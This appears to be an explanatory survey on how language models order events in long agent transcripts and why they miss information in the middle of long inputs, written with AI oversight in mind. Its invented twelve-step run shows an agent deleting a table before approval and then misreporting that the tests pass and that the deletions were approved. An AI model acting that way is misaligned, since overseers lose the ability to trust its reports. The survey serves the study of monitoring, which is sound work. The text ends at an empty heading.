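# How well language models track the order of events in long agent transcripts and logs

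## Kinds of event order and how accuracy is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions about that text. People increasingly use these models to read long records of work, often done by another model, and to report what happened, in what order, and whether it was acceptable. Whether the work was acceptable often depends on the order of events. For example, it is normal for an employee to delete a file after the owner agrees, but a problem if the owner agrees only afterwards. An unordered list of events would be the same in both cases.

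Researchers have measured how well models recover order in quite different ways, and their results only compare once one fixes a few terms.

### Agents, transcripts and logs

An agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, for example to run a command or query a database, and reading the results before it acts again. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the model and the harness together.

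A transcript is the full written record of one agent run: instructions, messages, tool calls and results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Some developers call it a trajectory or, as in OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a trace. A step is one numbered entry in a transcript. A log is a record written by a machine, such as a server or security system, usually with a time on each entry. A transcript may show only the order of its entries, without times.

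An overseer is a model that reads another agent's transcript and judges its conduct. Anthropic's guide distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a run from the outcome. For example, the agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An overseer with only the transcript can't check the database, so it has to check the agent's final claim against the earlier steps.

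Those steps can run very long. Models read text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters, but the figure depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page equates a million tokens to roughly 555,000 words or 2.5 million characters, compared with about 750,000 words for the company's older models. The same transcript therefore takes about a third more tokens than it did with the older models.

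The context window is the most tokens a model can read at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a million tokens for the company's current models. Everything counts toward that limit: instructions, tool definitions, every tool result, and the model's own output, including the text it writes to itself before it answers. A reasoning budget is a limit on this private text. When a run outgrows the window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. Any order of events that the summary leaves out is lost to whoever reads only the compacted version. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, even inside the window.

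### A run in twelve steps

The following invented run is short enough to hold in the head, and it goes wrong in two places.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to tidy up a database and fix the script that maintains it. |
| 2 | The user tells the agent to ask before deleting anything. |
| 3 | The agent lists the tables and finds two, A and B, that look unused. |
| 4 | The agent asks whether it may delete table A. |
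| 5 | The user approves deleting table A. |
| 6 | The agent deletes table A. |
| 7 | The agent runs the script's tests. |
| 8 | The tests pass. |
| 9 | The agent edits the script. |
| 10 | The agent deletes table B. |
| 11 | The user's approval for deleting table B arrives. |
| 12 | The agent reports that the tests pass and that the user approved the deletions. |

The transcript has an entry supporting each claim in step 12. The tests did pass, and there is an approval for each table. But the agent edited the script after the tests, so the current version is untested, and table B was already gone when its approval came. Someone who checked only whether the events occur in the transcript, and not their order, would accept the agent's report.

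### How a transformer knows where a token stands

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates each vector, layer after layer, with material from the others. Attention does the mixing. From each token's vector the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the tokens it may read, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

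Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key vector, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

This formula does not depend on token order, so shuffling the tokens would leave each one's weight unchanged. Two additions make order matter. The causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The position encoding represents each token's place in the text. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector. Most open models now use rotary encoding instead, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects the match score only through the distance between the two tokens.

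Models still get some information about absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced part of it to the causal mask. The model divides the attention weights by a sum so that they add up to 1, and under the mask that sum has one more term for each further token. Another part comes from the first token, which can attend only to itself and so passes a fixed signature on to the rest. In the small open models they examined, the effect was almost entirely confined to the first 25 tokens, so it would be little help 50,000 tokens into a transcript.

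A bigger difficulty for tracking events is that position encodings count tokens, and steps vary widely in length; an approval may take five tokens and a test result five thousand. *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects a request for the last x in a sequence. Suppose a matching token scores Δ higher than a non-matching one. For the later of two matching tokens to win even when they are adjacent, scores must fall by at least some amount δ with every token of distance from the end. A matching token i places back has then lost at least iδ, so once i is larger than Δ/δ, an irrelevant token at the very end outscores it.

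The derivation covers a single, simplified attention step, and a model with many layers can compensate for this problem. Small models still show it. Golovneva and colleagues trained four-layer models to recall the most recent bit that an instruction had marked for storage, with filler in between. With rotary encoding, the models erred 1.8% of the time at the distances they had trained on and 20.3% at longer ones. An encoding that can count selected tokens and skip the filler cut the error at longer distances to 4.9%. The scores of these toy models from 2024 don't predict how a frontier system would perform, but they give a reason to expect that identifying the most recent item of a kind is harder than detecting whether one exists.

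### Order on the page, order by the clock, causal order

Order on the page is the sequence in which entries appear in the text the model reads. Clock order is the sequence of their timestamps. In causal order, one event precedes another if information from the first could have reached the second. All three usually match when a single agent does one thing at a time, and people rarely distinguish them in that case.

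These orders can easily differ, though. Suppose the user sent the approval for table B at 10:04:10, the agent deleted the table at 10:04:12, and the message sat in a queue until the agent read it at 10:04:15. The transcript lists the deletion first, while a chat server log sorted by sending time lists the approval first. The approval could not have caused the deletion, because it had not reached the agent when it acted. The user had, in a sense, authorised the deletion, but the agent had no way of knowing that, which is what matters when judging its conduct.

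Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave causal order its classic definition, for networks of computers that exchange messages. Each computer or program is a process, and the events of one process form a sequence. Lamport's "happened before" relation, written a → b, is the smallest relation that obeys three rules:

1. Within one process, an earlier event happened before a later one.
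2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Saying that event a "happened before" event b means only that a could have affected b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In a team of agents, each agent counts as a process.

Concurrency makes causal order partial, meaning that some pairs of events have no order. Suppose two agents work in parallel, take three steps each, and exchange no messages. Their six events form 15 pairs. Only six pairs, three within each agent, have a causal order, and the other nine are concurrent. The six events can be listed in 20 different sequences without breaking the causal order. The transcript shows one of them, and which one may depend on whose output reached the disk first. A test that uses the transcript's sequence as its answer key will mark the other 19 wrong, though they are defensible.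 On parallel runs, a fair test of causal order scores only the pairs that have one.

Computer clocks drift between synchronisations, so comparing timestamps cannot definitively establish which of two events came first, according to Rutgers University's *Logical clocks*. Lamport instead gave each process a counter. A process advances its counter between events and attaches the count to each message it sends, and the receiving process moves its own counter past that count. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a lower number does not imply a → b, because the two events may be concurrent. All events can still be sorted by number, with ties broken by any fixed ranking of the processes, but a different set of valid counters can give a different sequence. In a later comment on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport traced the idea to special relativity,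 where observers can disagree about which of two events happened first.

A record can also omit the communication that shows which event came first. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The system may well place the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Agent transcripts have the same gap when a user approves something aloud or in a chat that the transcript leaves out.

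Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, applied this machinery to teams of agents. The opening example resembles steps 8 and 9 above. Someone changes a patch after it has passed its tests, and the old result should not justify merging the new version. In a longer example, one agent tests a patch, another scans it for security flaws, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the Committer receives the result. A further check then finds a failure, but the message about it is still in transit when the Committer decides. A monitor reading a single log in the order messages were sent would block the merge because the failure appears before the decision, even though merging was permissible given the information the Committer had.

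Bollig's monitor distinguishes the two situations with vector clocks. Each agent keeps one count for every agent in the team, recording how many of that agent's events are in the causal past of the agent keeping the count, and sends its counts with its messages. An overseer can use these counts to determine exactly what was visible to an agent when it made a decision, which is not possible with Lamport's single counters. If a transcript lacks the counts, the overseer has to work out what was visible from the messages, which may not be possible.

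### What a reader may have to recover

Questions about order come in several kinds, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. The twelve-step run includes an example of each.

| Kind of question | Question about the run | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two events came first | Did the approval for table B come before its deletion? | No: deletion at 10, approval at 11 |
| The full sequence | In what order did the approvals, deletions, test result and edit occur? | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
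| The n-th occurrence | Which table did the agent delete second? | Table B |
| The latest value | What is the test status of the current script? | Untested since step 9 |
| The earliest cause | Which step first broke the user's instruction? | Step 10 |

A question about the order of two events is the easiest to guess, since random guessing is right half the time. Finding the n-th occurrence also requires counting. Finding the latest value requires only the last relevant entry, not a full ordering, but a model can confuse that entry with earlier ones that look just like it. A stale value is an earlier value given in answer to a question about the latest one, such as "passing" in answer to the question about the script. Finding the earliest cause requires judgement as well as order, because the reader must decide which steps were faults at all. Researchers use the term "failure attribution"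 for the task of identifying the agent and the earliest step that made a run fail.

A wrong answer to any of these has at least two possible sources. An overseer that accepts "the tests pass" may have missed the edit in step 9, or it may have found the edit but placed it before the test result. The verdict is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which error occurred. Strictly, an order error is a wrong answer about which event came first when the model found both events. Missing an event is a search failure, and it may be partly due to a position effect, which is a change in accuracy caused only by where the event appears in the input.

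A tester can separate errors in finding events from errors in ordering them by first asking whether each event occurs, then scoring order only in the cases where the model found both. Naming both events in the question also helps, though the model still has to locate them. If a benchmark does neither, its score combines both kinds of error, so a low score is weak evidence that the model orders events poorly.

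### Exact match, pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau

Suppose that a record has n events in a known order, with no ties, and that the model returns all n in some order of its own. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of events. Let C be the number of pairs that the answer has in the right order and D the number it has the wrong way round. Then:

- exact match = answers with the whole sequence right / all answers
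- pairwise accuracy = C / (n(n − 1)/2)
- Kendall's tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for orderings with no relation, and −1 for a complete reversal. Since every pair here is either right or wrong, C + D is the total number of pairs, and tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. The two measures therefore differ only in scale. For example, a pairwise accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a tau of 0.5.

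*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how well model ratings of school lessons match experts' ratings and pupils' learning, defines tau in a way that shows its link to pairs. Each ranking becomes a table with a row and a column for every item. In the simplest version, the cell for items i and j holds 1 if i ranks above j and −1 if it ranks below. Tau is the sum of the products of matching cells, divided by the product of the tables' sizes (the square root of the sum of their squared cells). Each pair appears twice, so the sum is 2(C − D) and the divisor is n(n − 1), which gives the formula above.

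Ten events make 45 pairs. Here is what the measures do with a few possible answers.

| Answer | Pairs right | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 45 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Two neighbours swapped | 44 | 0.978 | 0.956 | 0 |
| Last event moved to the front | 36 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.000 | −1.000 | 0 |

If a ten-event list has one adjacent swap, 44 pairs are right and 1 is wrong, so tau is 43/45, or 0.956. Exact match scores both this answer and a complete reversal as zero. Exact match also falls as lists get longer, even when the model is equally accurate on each pair. If a model puts each pair of neighbours in the right order 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a list of ten entirely right about 83% of the time and a list of a hundred about 14% of the time. So a drop in exact match on longer lists doesn't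 prove that longer inputs make the model worse at ordering events. It is much better to report both exact match and tau for each list size, as *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) does in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sorting historical events.

None of the formulas covers an answer that leaves an event out. If a model returns nine of ten events in perfect order, it gets 36 pairs right, which is a score of 1.0 on the pairs it returned but 0.8 on all 45 pairs. The higher score measures only ordering, while the lower one also counts the failure to find an event. Both are legitimate, but a reader comparing two benchmarks needs to know which one each used.

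Lapata's *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering* (2006) proposed tau for evaluating programs that arrange sentences or facts, and showed that it correlates reliably with human ratings and reading times. For prose, then, a nearly right order is nearly as good as a right one. Tau is less suited to transcripts, because it gives every pair of events the same weight, while an overseer's verdict may depend on one or two pairs. If a model's answer for the twelve-step run swaps steps 8 and 9, the edit comes before the passing tests, and if it also swaps steps 10 and 11, the approval for table B comes before its deletion. The answer still has 64 of 66 pairs right, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.970 and a tau of 0.939. Yet in that order, everything the agent reported in step 12 would be true.

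## Information missed in the middle of long inputs

A model can only put events in order if it finds them. Finding them is trivial in the twelve-step run, but a real transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the entry that determines the verdict may be a single line in the middle. Research on long inputs began with the simpler problem of finding one fact, and much of what people now believe about how models handle long records goes back to a 2023 result.

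### What longer windows seemed to offer

Until about 2023, developers often trained transformers on inputs of only 512 to 2,048 tokens, because attention's memory and computation grow with the square of the input's length. Better hardware and algorithms then allowed context windows of 4,096, 32,000 and even 100,000 tokens. A longer window does not guarantee that a model will use everything in it. This limitation is not obvious from the design, because attention lets each token draw directly on any earlier one, however far back.

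Perplexity, the usual check on long-context models, hardly tested this assumption. It measures how badly a model predicts each next token of a text. Most tokens are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so a model can have good perplexity on a long document while making almost no use of its first half.

### The same document in different places

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's accuracy depends on where the answer appears in a long input. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens, and exactly one contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had picked as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers changed only the position of the passage with the answer, so any change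 in accuracy came from its position.

These are their results for 20 passages, as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The second column shows results with no passages, and the last shows results with only the right passage.

| Model | No passages | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
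| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

The widely cited results come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its accuracy fell 22 percentage points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth, and it regained fewer than half of those points when the passage moved to the end. A plot of accuracy against the passage's position is U-shaped. Psychologists have found a similar curve in people, who recall the first and last items of a list best.

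When the answer was in the middle of twenty passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was lower than with no passages (53.8% against 56.1%). The test's design may explain some of the gap. The prompt told the model to use only the search results, so it wasn't supposed to answer from memory if it missed the right passage, and the other passages offered plausible wrong answers. Still, the comparison shows that giving a model twenty passages that included the answer could leave the user worse off than giving it none.

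The effect is much smaller in the other rows. Claude-1.3's accuracy differed by only 4.2 points between the best and worst positions. Adding the distractors lowered its accuracy far more, from 76.1% with the right passage alone to 60.1% with that passage in the best of the twenty positions. LongChat's accuracy dropped as the passage moved away from the start and barely recovered at later positions. So even in 2023, the size and shape of the effect depended heavily on the model.

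A longer context window didn't help. OpenAI also sold a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a window four times as long, and its accuracy on the same 20 passages was within 0.3 points of the ordinary version's at every position tested. The inputs were short by today's standards, averaging about 2,950 tokens for 20 passages and about 4,420 for 30.

The second task used almost no natural language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-window version fell as low as 45.6% with 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues put the question before the data as well as after it, the same model got every answer right. If the question comes only at the end, the causal mask forces the model to process each pair without knowing which one matters. Repeating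 the question helped very little in the passages task, where a model has to judge relevance and can't just match a string.

Liu and colleagues still found the U-shaped pattern when they used random distractors, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model they had done so. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models but showed the same pattern. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version favoured only information at the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed the full U.

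### Needle tests and their near-perfect scores

A simpler test, the needle-in-a-haystack test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023, soon became standard. The tester inserts one short fact, the needle, at a chosen depth in a long filler text and asks the model to retrieve it. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) uses a version from RULER, a set of long-context tests. In this version, the filler repeats a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. The needle gives a seven-digit "special magic number" for a random key, and the question asks for that key's number.

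Strong models can now find a fact planted in the middle of a long input almost without error. *HISA* (2026), a paper on more efficient attention, shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieves such a fact nearly perfectly at every depth in inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even when the document nearly fills the model's input limit of about a million tokens. These results show that transformers can retrieve information from the middle of a long input.

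Needle-in-a-haystack tests are weaker evidence about real documents, mostly because the needle is so easy to recognise. It shares its wording with the question, and nothing else in the filler resembles it. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) reports that one model with ordinary full attention scored 100% at 128,000 tokens with a single needle, but 75% when the input held many needles with different keys. Agent transcripts look much more like the second case, since they may contain forty test runs and a dozen approvals in almost the same words.

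A needle can also be conspicuous. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), from a small developer, reports that the model often retrieved the needle and remarked that it looked out of place. Repetitive filler can also make a test longer without making it harder. *Latest Exact Match Attention* proposes a new kind of attention whose internal state stops changing after 13 or 21 repetitions of the filler, so further repetitions don't change its answer. This is a mathematical property of one unusual design, and ordinary transformers don't share it.

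Finding a single fact can't answer a question about something missing from the text, such as whether a deletion had no prior approval. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test, the model receives a text and a copy with parts removed, and has to name the missing parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash finds single facts anywhere in its context window. With reasoning on, it scored 95.4% on AbsenceBench's number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes from GitHub, according to a summary by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models.

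### Where the effect stands now

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test on much newer models. They put the right document in the same five places as Liu and colleagues, asked 500 questions per language at each place, and recorded the largest difference in accuracy between any two places. In English, this gap was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the test, compared with 22.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, so position now has very little effect on large models in English. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic and 9.8 for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. Most of the curves still have a faint U shape.

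Reasoning made the curves even flatter, and Li and colleagues call such models nearly immune to the effect. For documents, the claim rests on two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also analyzed 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had cited documents but left out the most relevant one. They found no clear reason in the remaining third. This suggests that reasoning helps largely because the model compares candidates before choosing one.

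The test was easy, though. Its documents are short encyclopedia passages, like the 20 that Liu and colleagues used, which came to about 2,950 tokens. The inputs were therefore probably a few thousand tokens long, or less than 1% of a million-token window. The distractors were random documents, whereas the 2023 test used the most misleading ones a search system could find. A small gap under these conditions is encouraging for short prompts, but it is weak evidence about how models handle long transcripts.

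Results are less reassuring on a harder test. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of the task itself. The model had to solve a school mathematics problem placed either at the very end of the prompt or in the middle, surrounded by 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. In one condition the filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, and in another it was problems without solutions. The table shows results for the four newest models.

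| Model | Change from end to middle, solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens | Correct at end, unsolved problems as filler, 8,000 tokens | Correct in middle, same filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 points | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 points | 98% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 points | 100% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 points | 100% | 44% |

When the filler was unsolved problems, all four models lost 16 to 56 points across the three lengths. Three of the four had reasoning switched on. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so a difference of a few points could be noise, but these drops are too large for that.

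It is less clear what the drops measure, because a model that answers the wrong problem hasn't necessarily overlooked the right one. When a prompt is full of unsolved problems, the natural one to answer is the last. Zhang and colleagues' own checks partly support this explanation. Among the five older models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. Placing the target problem twice in the middle, which marks it out from the others, raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92%. But it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only from 68% to 72%, so uncertainty about which problem to solve can't fully explain the drops. A second copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens.

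An overseer faces a similar task when it has to find one instruction or approval among many that look alike. The results suggest that, for this task, having similar items nearby matters at least as much as the target's distance from the start or end of the input.

Smaller studies also report mixed results. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens and detected no loss in the middle, though an exploratory run with three times as many items per prompt showed a possible one. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy is lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs, but most models do best in the middle when the task is to fill in a missing sentence. *MGAL*'s explanation is that opening and closing sentences tend to resemble each other, while those in between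 contain concrete details that are easy to match.

The middle of a document often holds a different kind of content from its ends. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in 69.0% of the missing blocks at the front of computer-checkable proofs and 46.4% of those in the middle. Position alone may not explain the gap, because the middle of a proof also holds its hardest steps. Only an experiment that moves the same item to different positions, as Liu and colleagues did, can separate the two effects. Agent transcripts have the same problem, since most of the complicated work happens in the middle.

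*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade long answers, includes the experiment closest to an overseer's job. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o detected errors less reliably in longer responses, and less reliably in the middle of a response than at its beginning or end. Because the model is old, its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current graders are. However, the position effect also appeared in this task, which required the model to judge the text.

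Few tests of current models vary the needle's position in inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and most of those use a single needle. The developer of SAGE Celer 2.6 tested up to 256,000 tokens and reports a loss of 4 to 6% in the central part of inputs longer than 100,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists results as of March 2026 for a harder test, which uses eight needles and up to a million tokens and asks for a particular one of several near-identical items. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. These scores reflect counting the items as well as finding them, and they aren't broken down by position. Developers publish few relevant results. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven well-known families of long-context tests in the main results tables of four flagship releases from 2026 and found none.

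### When the input nearly fills the window

Older studies that used inputs of a few thousand tokens usually found the U-shaped pattern, while some that used 100,000 tokens did not. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suspected that part of this disagreement comes from how much of its window each model had filled. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and filled each window to between 6% and 100%.

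They put a few relevant sentences at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and computed two differences:

- primacy = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle
- recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

If primacy and recency are both positive, the curve is U-shaped and its depth is their sum. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 2023 results, for example, give a primacy of 22.0 points, a recency of 9.4 and a depth of 31.4.

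Veseli and colleagues found the U-shaped accuracy curve in all six models when inputs filled up to about half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning fell steeply, to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. The U therefore disappeared, and accuracy was higher the closer a fact was to the end. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, shows a similar pattern in long inputs, where models often did better with a needle in the middle than with one at the start.

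This is the more worrying shape for transcripts, because the user's instructions usually come at the beginning. In the twelve-step run, the rule to ask before deleting anything is step 2. If the slope holds for current models, an overseer reading a transcript that nearly fills its window would be most likely to miss the rule it has to enforce. But the six models are no longer current, and Google's result shows that at least one other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can find a single fact at the beginning of a nearly full window. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a model with a million-token window.

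Veseli and colleagues also separated finding a fact from reasoning with it. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about one of the facts involved. Suppose the text states that John's kitchen has a marble floor and that Ethan is in John's kitchen. The reasoning question is whether Ethan is in a room with a marble floor, and the simpler question is whether John's kitchen has one. Llama-3.3-70B answered 74% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the simpler question right, and 35% when it got it wrong. Position mattered much less when the model had found the fact, and for some models accuracy barely changed with position. So most of the position effect in reasoning came from failing to find the fact.

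### Explanations from the architecture

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the U-shaped pattern, one of which applies even to untrained transformers. In such a model, queries and keys are random, so on average no token matches better than another, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the last token of a four-token input takes a quarter of its new content from each of the four, so no position has an advantage.

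In the second layer, the fourth position again takes a quarter from each of the four positions, but each position now holds a mixture of tokens. Token 1 dominates the combined result because it is in all four mixtures and makes up the whole of the first, while token 4 is in only one.

Transformers also have residual connections, which add the attention step's output to each token's existing vector. The last token therefore keeps much of its own content at every layer. If the existing vector and the attention output get equal weight, the input tokens' shares in the last token's final vector form a U, with larger shares at the start and end of the input than in the middle.

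| Share of each token in the last token's final vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the general case. Let x be a token's place as a fraction of a very long input, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. After H layers of attention alone, its influence on the last token is

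ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the predicted influence is the same at every position in the input. With two or more layers, it rises without limit towards the beginning and falls to zero at the end. Residual connections then add a spike at x = 1, the last token. Chowdhury tested the prediction on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, with inputs of 2,048 tokens, and the measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. Switching off rotary encoding made practically no difference. The valley was deeper in the trained model, where the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with about 100 before training.

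The spike covers only the last token of the prompt, which normally belongs to the question, so the architecture alone wouldn't favour the last document. Chowdhury found that training spreads the advantage over the final 10 to 15% of the input, which means the right-hand side of the U that users see is partly learned.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, instead estimated how strongly each layer mixes tokens in trained models. They identify the causal mask as pulling influence towards the beginning of the input, while residual connections and any position encoding that favours nearby tokens pull it towards the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory without residual connections. *Kinetic theory for Transformers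 and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) derives the U-shaped pattern from similar effects, in which later tokens keep reusing early ones and position favours recent ones.

The preference also seems to depend little on meaning. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position in the input contributes to predicting the next word in four models. The profiles were almost identical for normal text and for the same kind of text with its words scrambled. The input windows were only 10 to 50 words long, so this is evidence about a general tendency and not about long records.

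### Explanations from training and attention sinks

A rival explanation is that the U-shaped curve comes from what models have to do during training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models that learned the first task tended to start from the beginning of the list, and models that learned the second did best near the end. GPT-2 models that learned both showed the U. On this view, the U is a sensible adaptation, because predicting ordinary text sometimes requires information from far back and very often requires recent information.

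Training a model to recall the full list seems to produce the early advantage only if the model reads in one direction. When Salvatore and colleagues trained T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, on the full-list task, it showed no preference for the beginning. A recurrent network, which reads strictly from left to right as causally masked models do, showed that preference. Llama-3.2 1B, the largest model they trained, recalled nearly everything even after learning both tasks, and the U-shaped pattern remained only in which items it tended to name first.

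Liu and colleagues had found a compatible result in 2023 with Flan-UL2, another model whose encoder reads in both directions. Its score varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was within the 2,048-token length used in training, but it also showed the U on longer inputs. A causal mask over the documents therefore isn't necessary for the U to appear, and training on texts that are too short can be enough to produce it.

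In other studies, changes to training reduced the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes FILM-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained on questions whose answers lay in a segment of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. FILM-7B largely overcame the loss in the middle with no change to the architecture. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B during additional training on long texts. At first the model had particular trouble predicting the answer when the needle was 30 to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but this difficulty decreased substantially with training.

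Attention sinks are the third candidate. The softmax forces the weights of each attention head (one of a layer's parallel attention units) to add up to 1, so each head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In most trained models, much of that weight goes to the first token, which usually carries no meaning. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a measurement in which 46.7% of all attention went to the first token in a model with 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate that lets a head output nothing cut this to 4.8%.

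It is unclear whether sinks cause the position effect. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the sinks in their models, the advantage of the beginning disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, while recall of recent items didn't change. This is good evidence that sinks support the advantage of the beginning in those models, but losing that advantage doesn't improve recall from the middle. Rizwan and colleagues trained four tiny models of about a million parameters each and found that sink strength and position bias varied independently. The gate also failed to reproduce its published effect at that size, so their result can't show how large models behave. It does mean that removing the sink isn't enough to show that a model uses its context window evenly.

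Correcting attention directly has had mixed results too. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested using attention to move the most relevant documents to the end of the prompt. An automated research system produced most of the paper. On one Llama-2 model, sorting repeatedly gave much higher accuracy than sorting once. Correcting the attention scores for position bias before a single sort closed only 37% of that gap, and a similar correction had no effect on a second model. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to doubt that skewed attention is the whole problem.

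### Whether the effect is inevitable

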